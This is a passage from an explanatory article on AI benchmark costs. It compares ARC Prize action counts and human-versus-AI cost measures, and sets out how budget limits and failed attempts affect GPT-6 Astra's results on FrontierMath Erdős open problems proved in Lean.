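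ARC Prize counts both dollars and actions, because the number of actions shows how much experience an agent needs, which is the same resource that AIXI economises on. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels.

The comparison with people depends on which costs are counted. ARC Prize paid its participants about $12.78 per game before bonuses, but estimates that the energy their brains used would cost 0.067 cents, roughly 19,000 times less. It considers the energy figure the more appropriate comparison with AI. But the charges for Astra are the provider's selling prices, which have to cover hardware and staff as well as electricity. A better approach would compare the participants' fee with Astra's charges, and the brain's energy with the data centre's electricity.

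### Solved problems and the attempts behind them

A fixed budget makes results easier to compare, but its size affects the score. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models the same 68 open problems associated with mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean so that a program could check it.

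*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and some changes to the setup. Astra solved five problems in total across all attempts.

| Problem number | Successful attempts | Charge for each success |
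|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every success on the three additional problems cost more than $300, so none would have counted under the benchmark's limit. With a limit of $700, at least one success on each problem would have counted. But Epoch AI changed the setup and the number of attempts along with the budget, so these results don't show how much the larger budget alone helped.

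The charges in the table also exclude failed attempts. The two successes in the benchmark run cost a total of $465, but the whole run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solved problem. All the attempts cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each of the five solved problems. Nobody knew beforehand which problems Astra could solve, so the total should include the cost of the failed attempts. Someone who only wanted to repeat the disproof of problem 74 could expect to pay far less.

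Requiring proofs in Lean shifts most of the work of checking them to the model. Mathematicians no longer have to spend days reading each proposed proof, but the model has to use part of its budget to write out every step. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, an OpenAI model's proof took up 18 pages and a later version in Lean ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. Astra may therefore have found arguments that it didn't have enough time or tokens to formalise. The harness includes a tool that reports the remaining time and tokens, so the models didn't have to guess how much they had left.

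More of the problems have since been solved, bringing the total to 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. The total includes solutions by humans and machines at any level of spending, so it isn't comparable with Astra's two.
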